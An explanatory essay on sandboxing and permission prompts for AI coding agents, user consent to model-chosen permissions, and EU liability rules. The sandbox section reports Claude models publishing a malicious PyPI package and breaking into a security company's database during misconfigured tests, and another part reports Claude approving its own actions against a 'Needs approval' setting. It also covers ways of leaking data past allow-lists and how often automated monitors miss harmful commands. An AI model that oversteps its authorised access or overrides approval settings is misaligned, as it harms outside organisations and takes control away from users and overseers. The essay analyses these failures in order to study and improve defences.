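| Adds other data it can read to a genuine request | Possible | Possible | Possible |
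| The service keeps or sells the page | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Checking the account requires software that can read the contents of encrypted requests. Claude Code's standard network filter doesn't do this. It allows or blocks each request based on the name of the requested site. Anthropic warns that code can sometimes use an approved name to reach an unapproved site. It also warns against allowing broad sites such as GitHub, where an attacker can easily have an account.

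A list also has to deal with sites that nobody anticipated. OpenAI (2026) published part of the configuration it uses for Codex on its own staff's machines. The configuration allows Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's own domains, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar sites. Blocking Pastebin alone would achieve little, since many other sites accept text from strangers. The approval rule provides most of the protection, and how well it works depends on the person or system that gives approval.

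A Chrome extension doesn't have an allow-list of this kind by default. Host permissions control which sites' data an extension can read, but an attacker can configure their own server to accept the extension's requests. A developer can limit where the background script connects by adding a policy to the manifest. But an extension that can change a page can often still make the page send data elsewhere, for example by loading an image from an address that contains the data.

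The surest way to prevent these leaks is to change the task so the code no longer needs both kinds of access. If the summariser used a small model on the user's own computer, it wouldn't have to contact a server, and a sandbox could block all its connections. The summaries might be worse and the computer would need enough memory to run the model, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for someone who mainly summarises private email.

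### When the sandbox is open by mistake

A sandbox protects its users only if it is set up correctly, and they may not notice when it isn't. A recent case involves Anthropic, which has more expertise in this area than almost any owner of a personal tool. In July 2026, the company found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

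Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs that July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed either.

That review missed some of the runs with internet access. In September, Anthropic published an assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months. By then the company had searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

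In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. Claude then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic blames the models as well as the configuration. It found that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had acted recklessly to complete their task. But it believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Because they were connected, the models didn't have to break out of anything. Even a correctly configured sandbox can have an unknown flaw that lets code escape, and OpenAI's models escaped through one in a test the company disclosed the same month.

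The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse, since a model told it has no internet access has reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A further check of its internal tests found other misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

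If a component that Claude Code's sandbox needs is missing, the agent by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A user who overlooks the warning may let the agent work unattended, believing it is confined. Claude Cowork is safer in this respect because it doesn't run code at all if its virtual machine can't start. Claude Code has a setting that makes it refuse to run commands when the sandbox is unavailable, and anyone who relies on the sandbox should turn that setting on.

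A project folder can also contain its own configuration. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a folder's contents before asking the user whether to trust the folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in a project's settings file, and it ran as soon as a developer opened the project. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such settings.

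Documentation often gives users little help in judging a sandbox. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, praises Anthropic's account of its designs but complains that the makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly. Users can test a sandbox themselves by asking the agent to run two commands, one that creates an empty file outside the project and one that contacts a harmless site they haven't approved. If they refuse any request to run either command outside the sandbox, both should fail. Users don't need to be able to read code to do this, and it would have exposed an open internet connection like the one in Anthropic's tests. The check covers only those two actions, and it's worth repeating after an update or a change of settings.

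## How well people judge permission prompts

Sandboxes reduce the number of permission prompts, but each remaining prompt protects only users who understand it and are willing to refuse. Long before coding agents existed, researchers measured how often users meet both conditions, first with phone apps and later with browser extensions.

### Warnings at installation

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people used the list. In a survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security. Of the 24 who had installed an app unaided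 before, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who ignored it said they used to read it.

Most users would not have understood the permission list even if they had read it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents (3%) correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half the answers included at least one correct option. But lab participants also did badly on a simpler question, which was whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. After going through the app's permissions, nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

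In 11 of the 14 wrong answers, participants thought the app could do something it couldn't. One person reasoned that an app with network access could presumably send a message. To know what an app couldn't do, a user had to know which of Android's 134 permissions were missing from its list. A participant with some experience writing Android apps made the same mistake.

Five of the 25 participants knew about the permissions list and could explain most of the permissions on it. Felt and colleagues hoped that such people would warn others through reviews, which 22 of the 25 read before installing the coupon app. That can't happen with a private extension, because it has no reviews.

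People have similar misunderstandings about browser extensions. *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 353 people who used extensions. Only 35% remembered seeing an install dialogue like Chrome's, and 54% knew that an extension could read usernames and passwords and store them on an outside server. An ad blocker with access to every page can read passwords, and 85% of the participants used an ad blocker. But when asked specifically about an ad blocker, only 41 people said it could read passwords, 142 said it couldn't, and the rest didn't know.

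People seem to judge an extension by its purpose rather than by what it can access. Someone who installs the all-sites version of the page summariser may accept a warning that it can read and change all their data without realising that this includes their bank password.

The wording of the warning makes some difference. Kariryaa and colleagues asked people what an extension could do before and after showing each of them the dialogue from one of three browsers. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average score was 1.69 beforehand. Afterwards it was 2.60 for people who saw Chrome's dialogue, 2.16 for Firefox's and 1.29 for Safari's. Only Safari's dialogue mentioned passwords and credit cards, but it covered only the ability to read pages, and four of the five scored questions were about other things, such as replacing adverts. The vivid example may have drawn attention away from those other abilities.

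### When people heed warnings, and when they stop

People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (2013) used data from over 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty security certificates. Bitdefender reports that users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and quotes the researchers as saying that a warning's design can greatly affect what users do.

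Browsers show a malware warning only when there is a specific reason for suspicion, but permission prompts appear for legitimate and malicious programs alike, so users have to tell them apart themselves. Most prompts are for something harmless, so people learn that approving is fine. This leads to approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to prompts after seeing them repeatedly.

Repetition makes even people who know exactly what to refuse less likely to refuse it. In a three-week field experiment, 102 students downloaded and ranked apps each weekday from a store that the researchers secretly ran. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and made them pass a quiz on the list. Students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 64% by the end, although they had seen only about five warnings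 a day.

About half of the students saw a warning that always looked the same, and their rejection rate fell to 55%. The others saw a warning that kept changing its appearance, and their rate fell only to 76%. Both groups had learned the same rules, so the difference is probably due to attention rather than understanding.

### What developers say about agents' prompts

A coding agent can produce more than five prompts in a few minutes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle these prompts, then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

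Most respondents (77%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely than other requests, and 56% said they would never grant an agent administrator access. Being selective is a reasonable way to cope, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous request while skimming.

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review permission prompts carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about seven kinds of action that agents ask to perform, such as reading secret files, running destructive commands or using the internet. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

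How well people judge permission prompts matters because some of an agent's actions leave no trace in the code it writes. A developer could read every line of the finished currency extension and never learn that the agent had opened a file of passwords while writing it.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, an adjustment that matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

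In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. This doesn't show that reading diffs makes people more careful, because careful people may be more likely to read them.

Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers. In Felt and colleagues' Android research, 57% of survey respondents said they had cancelled an installation because of an app's permissions, but only 20% of the people interviewed in person could give details of a time they had done so. Developers therefore probably pay less attention to agents' prompts than they report.

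### A test with one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest direct test of how well people judge permission prompts, an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor hired them for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

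Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look harmful or go beyond the user's request. It blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports that the check alone stopped 800 commands and the person alone stopped six. The other figures follow by subtraction:

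| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As the table shows, the testers would have added little to the check. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people too, so having a person review whatever the check allows may add little protection.

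Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 5% of the time after 50 or more other prompts, compared with about 17% early on. Approval fatigue probably explains part of this difference. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and some testers may have reached 50 prompts because they were already clicking through quickly. The student experiment followed the same people for three weeks, so it is better evidence that repetition itself reduces attention.

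The 89% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't report for this experiment. Anthropic says that in an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, a version of the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, often because it misjudged what the user had authorised. Such cases are harder to judge than a command that is dangerous whoever asked for it, so the 89% may overstate how well the check works.

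### How far the result applies

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, ideally with several companies' tools.

The testers were not working on their own projects either, so a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. This may have made them careless. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% said they are more careful with prompts at work than on personal projects, so the stakes seem to matter. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so 13.6% is a weak estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands in their own work.

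Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

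Approving a command also differs from installing a program. The owner of the page summariser makes only one decision, perhaps with fresh attention, so the drop after 50 prompts matters less. But that decision is harder to get right, because an install prompt lists what the extension is allowed to do without showing what it will do, whereas a command appears on the screen in full. The extension also keeps its access until someone removes it. The research on Android and browser extensions is closer to this case than Anthropic's experiment, and its results are discouraging.

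People did much better in an experiment with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the user's tasks required. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading bank transactions or publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

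In one group, 34 people had to decide whether to approve each action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the excessive ones (96 of 238). Almost a third of those 96 approvals were for phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which many people may have considered helpful. Excluding the phone call, they approved 32% of the excessive actions.

Yan's participants refused most of what they should have refused, while Anthropic's testers refused about one command in seven. Several differences could explain this. There were only 18 prompts in Yan's study, and they described each action in ordinary language. More than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas a tester might see dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one. Yan's results come from a short simulation, but they suggest that people can judge prompts reasonably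 well when the prompts are few and easy to read.

### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The same people who click through permission prompts apparently do read some of what the agent shows them.

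One explanation is that users can judge a plan by what they want. Suppose the plan for the currency extension includes access to every website so that it will work in any shop. A user who wanted it for only one shop can object without understanding any code. Judging a prompt to run a particular shell command requires understanding the method, which the user may know nothing about. Users also see the plan before the work begins, while prompts interrupt the work.

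Other explanations are less flattering. Rejecting a plan is an easy way to improve it, so many of the rejections may concern design rather than safety. Plans may also be wrong more often than individual commands. If a user has already accepted a plan, approving the commands that carry it out is consistent and not necessarily inattentive. People who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with.

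Wu and colleagues' survey gives some support to the first of these. The most common reason developers gave for stepping in while an agent worked, selected by 65%, was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People are good at noticing when an agent isn't building what they wanted, but recognizing a dangerous command is a different skill.

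The 39% is therefore evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they would catch a dangerous step in one. Researchers could test this by repeating Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous action described in a plan. Even if people usually caught it, reviewing plans would not replace control over individual actions, because an agent can do something its plan never mentioned.

### Rules that replace prompts

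Many users avoid prompts by writing rules that approve commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules approve anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

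Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and advise tool makers not to treat it as a stable preference. A user who has approved 40 Python commands may write a rule allowing the next thousand mainly to stop the interruptions, so these choices should not be read as considered decisions about risk.

Companies could offer better ways to set permission rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between academic and commercial systems.

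Yan's experiment tested the promising idea of letting people set rules in plain language before the agent starts. A second group of 35 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

The group that wrote rules approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were prompted about, or 67%, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Selection could explain part of the difference, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts that they would probably have refused. But when the excessive actions that the rules settled automatically are included, 60% still went ahead, more than in the other group. Some participants also joined the rules group after random assignment had ended. Perhaps people felt that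 writing the rules had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

For a third group of 44 people, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and passed on the other ten actions, including all seven excessive ones. People should therefore have refused most of the prompts they saw, yet they approved 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than the group that saw all 18 prompts. Neither group saw enough prompts for much fatigue to build up, so cutting prompts might still help over a full working day. But the result does suggest that people won't automatically become stricter when a system sends them only the doubtful cases, especially if the prompt doesn't give a reason for the doubt. All three groups reported feeling highly in control of the assistant, including the group whose rules let the most excessive actions through.

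## Whether users can consent to permissions a model chose

A user's approval of a permission prompt may fall short of consent even if the user read the prompt carefully. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, borrows the phrase "moral magic" from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who observed that consent turns a trespass into a dinner party. With model-written code, a model has often both chosen the permissions and written the explanation of them, so it is unclear whether the user's approval can have that effect.

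### What valid consent requires

Most accounts of informed consent come from medicine and list five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consenting. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue that this list describes how courts and hospitals regulate consent better than it defines consent. They hold that a person gives informed consent when they intentionally authorise something, understand it substantially and are largely free from others' control.

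Disclosure isn't strictly necessary on this account, because a doctor who needs a familiar operation can understand it without an explanation. An experienced extension developer can consent to a manifest by reading it, but most users need someone to tell them what the permissions allow.

Authorising something also requires knowingly giving someone permission to act and accepting some responsibility for the result. A patient who simply submits to a doctor's orders has not authorised the treatment.

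Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from "effective" consent, which only has to satisfy an institution's rules. In one of their examples, 19-year-old Carol thinks carefully and agrees to give her twin sister a kidney. Her decision is informed and her own, but it isn't effective because her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21. A click on Chrome's install prompt can be effective without being informed, since it satisfies the browser's rules even if the user understood nothing.

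Critics think that much digital consent is not meaningful. Solove calls most privacy consent a fiction, partly because even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) argues that US law has come to rely more on consent while doubts about it have grown.

Richards and Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), write that consent is defective when it is unwitting, coerced or incapacitated. They consider digital consent most valid when people face the choice rarely, can easily picture the possible harm and have good reason to take the decision seriously. Installing an extension is a fairly rare choice, but a warning about "all websites" doesn't make the harm easy to picture. A coding agent's permission prompts are frequent, and the harm from approving one is also hard to picture.

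### The sceptical argument

The argument that approving a model's permissions is not consent goes as follows:

1. To consent to a permission, a person must understand what it allows and intend to authorise it.
2. The user did not write the permissions.
3. The user cannot judge whether the program needs them.
4. The user often has only the model's word for why the program needs them.
5. Therefore, the user's approval is not consent.

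Whether users can consent to permissions depends little on who wrote them, just as patients can consent to operations they could never have designed. Faden and Beauchamp call the source of a proposal "a matter of indifference" as long as the person authorises it autonomously.

The claim that users can't judge the permissions could mean that they don't know what the permissions allow, or that they don't know whether the program needs them. A user who knows that the all-sites summariser can read their bank's pages, but not whether it could work with less access, can still knowingly accept the risk, perhaps unwisely. The argument against consent therefore applies only to users who misunderstand what the summariser can read, such as someone who believes it is limited to news articles. Research on warnings suggests that these users are more typical.

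Taking someone's word can be reasonable. Patients usually trust a surgeon's explanation of why they need an operation, and they have grounds to do so because the surgeon is licensed, another doctor can give a second opinion, and a court can award damages for negligence. A user needs comparable grounds for trusting a model's explanation, and a confident tone doesn't provide them.

The argument that users can't consent to permissions a model chose may also apply too broadly. People don't write the permissions of the apps they install, few can judge them, and the developer's description is often the only explanation. If these facts rule out consent to model-written code, they also rule out consent to nearly every phone app.

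A sceptic could accept that conclusion, and Solove comes close to doing so. He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between full consent and none, and let it grant only a weak licence. The licence would be invalid if it defeated people's reasonable expectations or exposed them to unreasonable risk. Companies would also have to ask appropriately and put users' interests before their own. Under this proposal, a user's approval would let the summariser read a page to summarise it, but not keep a list of every page the user visits.

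In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer object that most critics of consent have not engaged with plausible ways to improve it. But Solove's proposal fits permission prompts well, because it lets an approval count as something between full consent and none.

### How model-written code differs from an installed app

A store app has a developer who can answer for its permissions, as GNOME requires, but a private extension written by a model has no such developer. The company that runs the model normally hasn't reviewed the manifest, and nobody can sue the model.

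The user of a private extension is also nominally its developer, and so is asking themselves for access. Consent normally gives another person permission to act and responsibility for acting properly. According to Faden and Beauchamp, the two people then usually share responsibility for the consequences, or the one who gave permission bears it all if the other acted with due care. Here there may be no second person, so the responsibility falls by default on a user who may not understand the code.

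This only partly answers the objection about installed apps. A store user may understand no more than the owner of a private extension, so their approvals can be equally weak forms of consent, but the store user has someone to hold responsible.

Consent is easier for people who ask a model for an extension because they know what they want it to do, while people who install one from a store have to rely on the listing. A private extension also has no publisher who could profit from collecting extra data.

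### An extension the user asked for

Suppose a user asks a model for the currency extension and says it is for one shop. If the manifest names only that shop, the user has mostly consented by making the request, because they know the extension has to read the shop's prices and change them on the page. They don't need to know what the permission is called, just as a patient can consent to surgery without knowing the names of the instruments.

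If the manifest names all sites, the extension gets more access than the user asked for, and Chrome shows no warning when they load the folder. At best, this is what Richards and Hartzog call unwitting consent.

Even if a user authorises a model to do whatever a job requires, that doesn't cover over-privilege. Converting prices in one shop, for example, doesn't require access to every site. Many people do think of consent as this kind of broad authorisation. In a US survey that Faden and Beauchamp cite, one of the most popular definitions of informed consent was letting the doctor do whatever is "necessary" or "best".

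The limit is less clear when the request is vague. "Convert prices into euros" could apply to one shop or to every shop. The model should ask which the user meant or start with the narrower access, since the user can easily add more later.

### A permission the agent adds midway

Suppose an agent is partway through building the page summariser. The user agreed to an extension that reads one page after a click, but the agent meets an error and asks to add access to all sites. The earlier agreement doesn't cover this. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an agent should work out helpful steps for itself but "should not invent new authority". The agent could therefore decide to rewrite a function, but access to all sites would be new authority. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent's limits stay in place when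 its plan changes.

A new approval is weaker when the agent requests it partway through the work, because the user wants the finished tool and refusing may seem to waste what has been done so far. Solove notes that consent requests often arrive when people want to do something else, and that people agree just to make the requests go away. The user can still refuse and tell the agent to find another solution, so this pressure isn't coercion.

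The new approval can be valid if the prompt makes clear what has changed. The *Lifecycle* survey recommends that a confirmation describe the effect of an action instead of restating the model's plan. For example, the prompt could be "This extension will be able to read every page you open, including your bank's" rather than "Update the manifest and continue?"

In tests in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved its own actions even when they had chosen the setting "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft, and when they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A guess about what the user wants shouldn't override an instruction to ask, even though this one may have been right and an unsent draft is low-risk. The setting seemed to mean that Claude would ask first, but the only way to prevent such inferences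 was to cut off its access to the tool entirely.

Consent is also weaker if the user can't withdraw it. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but reopening an old session restored it.

Even when users can withdraw consent, they may not be able to undo its effects. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, gives the example of an agent that shares the user's address with a restaurant while trying to book a table. When the agent fails to get a table and tries another restaurant, the first one still has the address. Similarly, removing all-sites access from the summariser doesn't retrieve the pages it has already sent.

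### A model that explains its request wrongly

Suppose the user notices the "cookies" permission in the currency extension's manifest and asks the model what it is for. The model answers that the extension needs it to remember the user's preferred currency. The "storage" permission would be enough for that, while "cookies" lets the extension read login cookies for every site it can access. The user accepts the explanation and loads the extension.

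This user has been more careful than most and still doesn't understand what they approved. Reading the prompt more closely would not have helped. The sceptical argument is strongest here because the user relied on what the model said, and it was wrong.

Users who hold a false belief about what they are approving lack understanding wherever the belief came from, so it makes no difference to their consent whether the model intended to deceive them. Some mistakes don't affect consent, though. If the model had only misnamed the file that stores the setting, the user would have made the same decision. A reasonable test is whether a correct explanation could have changed the user's mind.

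The model might also describe the permission correctly but give a false reason for it. Suppose it says that the extension will be able to read login cookies, but falsely adds that there is no other way to remember the currency. The user then understands the risk but doesn't know there is an alternative, so their approval is not properly informed. The same is true of a patient who agrees to surgery after being told that nothing else will work, when tablets would.

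Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may give a confident account that encourages people to trust it too much, and they say explanations must be faithful to what the system did. Users often can't check whether an explanation is faithful. Michael and Roesner, for example, could not verify the reason Claude gave for creating an email draft, because the product's internal workings are not public.

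### Consent to a purpose

One remedy is to have users approve a purpose and let software work out the permissions. The owner of the currency extension would approve "convert prices in this shop into euros", which they can judge without knowing what a host permission is. According to Noyan, this is more practical for agents than it was for employees, because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read when it assigns the work.

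Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose IntentCap, a system in which a language model drafts a short-lived set of permissions and a conventional program checks it before any action takes effect. The system combines the user's intent with workflow instructions, tool descriptions and the state of the machine, and each source can fill in only certain parts of the permissions. The permissions can narrow what the user authorised but never widen it.

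The main objection is that someone or something still has to interpret the purpose. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users can't specify in advance every permission an agent may need, because the possible actions are too numerous and depend on the situation. Parkinson and colleagues note that estimates of what a task requires can be too narrow or too broad.

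Current models are poor at judging what a user's request authorizes. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the permission checkers in three widely used coding agents approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions when they relied on the user's original request. The user may therefore consent to a purpose while a model decides, often wrongly, which actions that purpose covers.

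### Informed delegation

A user could instead knowingly let the model choose, as some patients leave treatment decisions to a doctor. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can autonomously authorise a physician to make all the decisions. The patient then consents to the arrangement rather than to each treatment. To consent to a coding agent's choices in this way, the user would need to know that they were handing over the choice, roughly how often such agents choose badly, and what a bad choice could expose.

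The comparison with a doctor is also the main weakness of this remedy, because a model, unlike a doctor, has no professional duties and no licence to lose. The law could impose some of these duties on the company that provides the model, starting with Solove's duty of loyalty. Without them, informed delegation mostly means that the user accepts the risk.

Broad delegation can also cover things the user never thought about. A US law once required people's consent each time a company disclosed which video they had watched. After lobbying by Netflix, Congress allowed a single consent to cover two years of viewing. Solove cites the concern that people who agree may forget they would rather keep some videos private. Someone who lets an agent choose all permissions for a year could make the same mistake, so the delegation should cover one project and then expire.

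### An independent explanation

A tool other than the model that wrote the code could explain the permissions. For the currency extension, it could read the manifest, report that the "cookies" permission allows access to login cookies, and search the code for any use of them. This would correct the model's false explanation without the user having to read JavaScript.

The main objection is that an accurate explanation of the permissions may be too long to read, while a short one may leave out what matters. Solove describes the same dilemma with privacy notices. The dilemma should be less severe for a small extension, whose manifest has far fewer entries than a privacy policy has clauses.

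A correct explanation also doesn't guarantee that the user understands it. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) discusses a stricter standard than a single click at the end of a long document. Under such a standard, a browser might ask "Could this extension read your bank's pages?" and install the extension only if the user answers correctly. One such question per installation seems reasonable, but if every agent prompt included one, users would soon start clicking through them.

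### Limits that no approval can lift

Some permissions could be unavailable even if the user approves them. Solove points out that people can consent to become firefighters, but the law doesn't let them consent to dangerously flammable products. Similarly, a coding agent could be permanently barred from reading saved passwords or gaining administrator rights. Jenkins and colleagues suggest putting fixed gates around certain actions and letting the agent decide the rest. As with a sandbox, software outside the model would have to enforce these limits.

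The main objection to a fixed limit is paternalism, since people have a strong claim to run what they like on their own computers. A fixed limit would also block some legitimate tools, such as password managers and ad blockers. And the company that sets the limits may have interests of its own. Google makes Chrome and sells advertising, so users have reason to be wary of letting it decide how much an ad blocker may do.

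For a small personal extension, the best approach is probably to have the owner consent to a purpose and an independent tool explain the resulting manifest. The owner knows the purpose, and a tool can describe a short manifest accurately. Fixed limits are easiest to justify where the harm would be irreversible or would fall on other people, who haven't approved anything.

### Responsibility when consent fails

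A user who hasn't validly consented to a permission hasn't accepted responsibility for it in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. They may still be to blame for carelessness, for example by running code they haven't read on a computer that holds their colleagues' messages. The company that provides the model may also be to blame if its tool predictably requests too much access or misdescribes it. Corren (2023) argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that regulators should account for the burden consent places on individuals, as they already do for the burden regulation places on companies.

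EU product liability law doesn't depend on consent in this way. A manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The current wording of that date comes from a May 2026 correction.

The directive's introduction, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but excludes "mere source code", which counts as information. It treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software.

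EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and not all will meet the deadline. According to Januschewsky, the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the new rules may take effect late in Austria.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security rather than compensation. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that manufacturers must now give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The rules cover apps and computer programs as well as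 devices. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

### Code for private use

The Product Liability Directive applies only to products that someone places on the market or puts into service, and both terms require a commercial activity. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* gives these definitions from the original proposal, and the final directive kept the requirement. The directive therefore does not cover people who have a model write a tool for themselves outside a commercial activity, even though its definition of a manufacturer, quoted by DataGuidance, includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". The Cyber Resilience Act also covers only products that someone supplies commercially.

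| Activity | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a model-written extension for private use | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Using one in a business without supplying it to others | Can apply | Does not apply |
| Sharing one as open-source software outside any business | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Offering one to the public as part of a business, even free of charge | Applies | Applies |
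| Selling the coding tool that wrote it | Applies to the tool | Applies to a tool that users install |

A person can therefore move between rows without changing any code. Januschewsky, who works in communications and builds software with Claude Code, planned to start testing an email app with other users in mid-December. Anyone who offers such an app commercially is liable for it as a manufacturer, even if a model wrote most of the code.

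The owner of a private extension may have a claim against the company that sold the coding tool, but only for certain kinds of harm. If a defect causes the tool itself to delete the owner's photographs, the claim is fairly straightforward, since the directive covers the destruction of private data. If an extension the tool wrote leaks a login cookie and a thief empties the owner's bank account, the claim is much weaker. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that companies selling AI agents will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The company could also argue that its tool supplied only source code, and it is unclear how courts would treat that argument.

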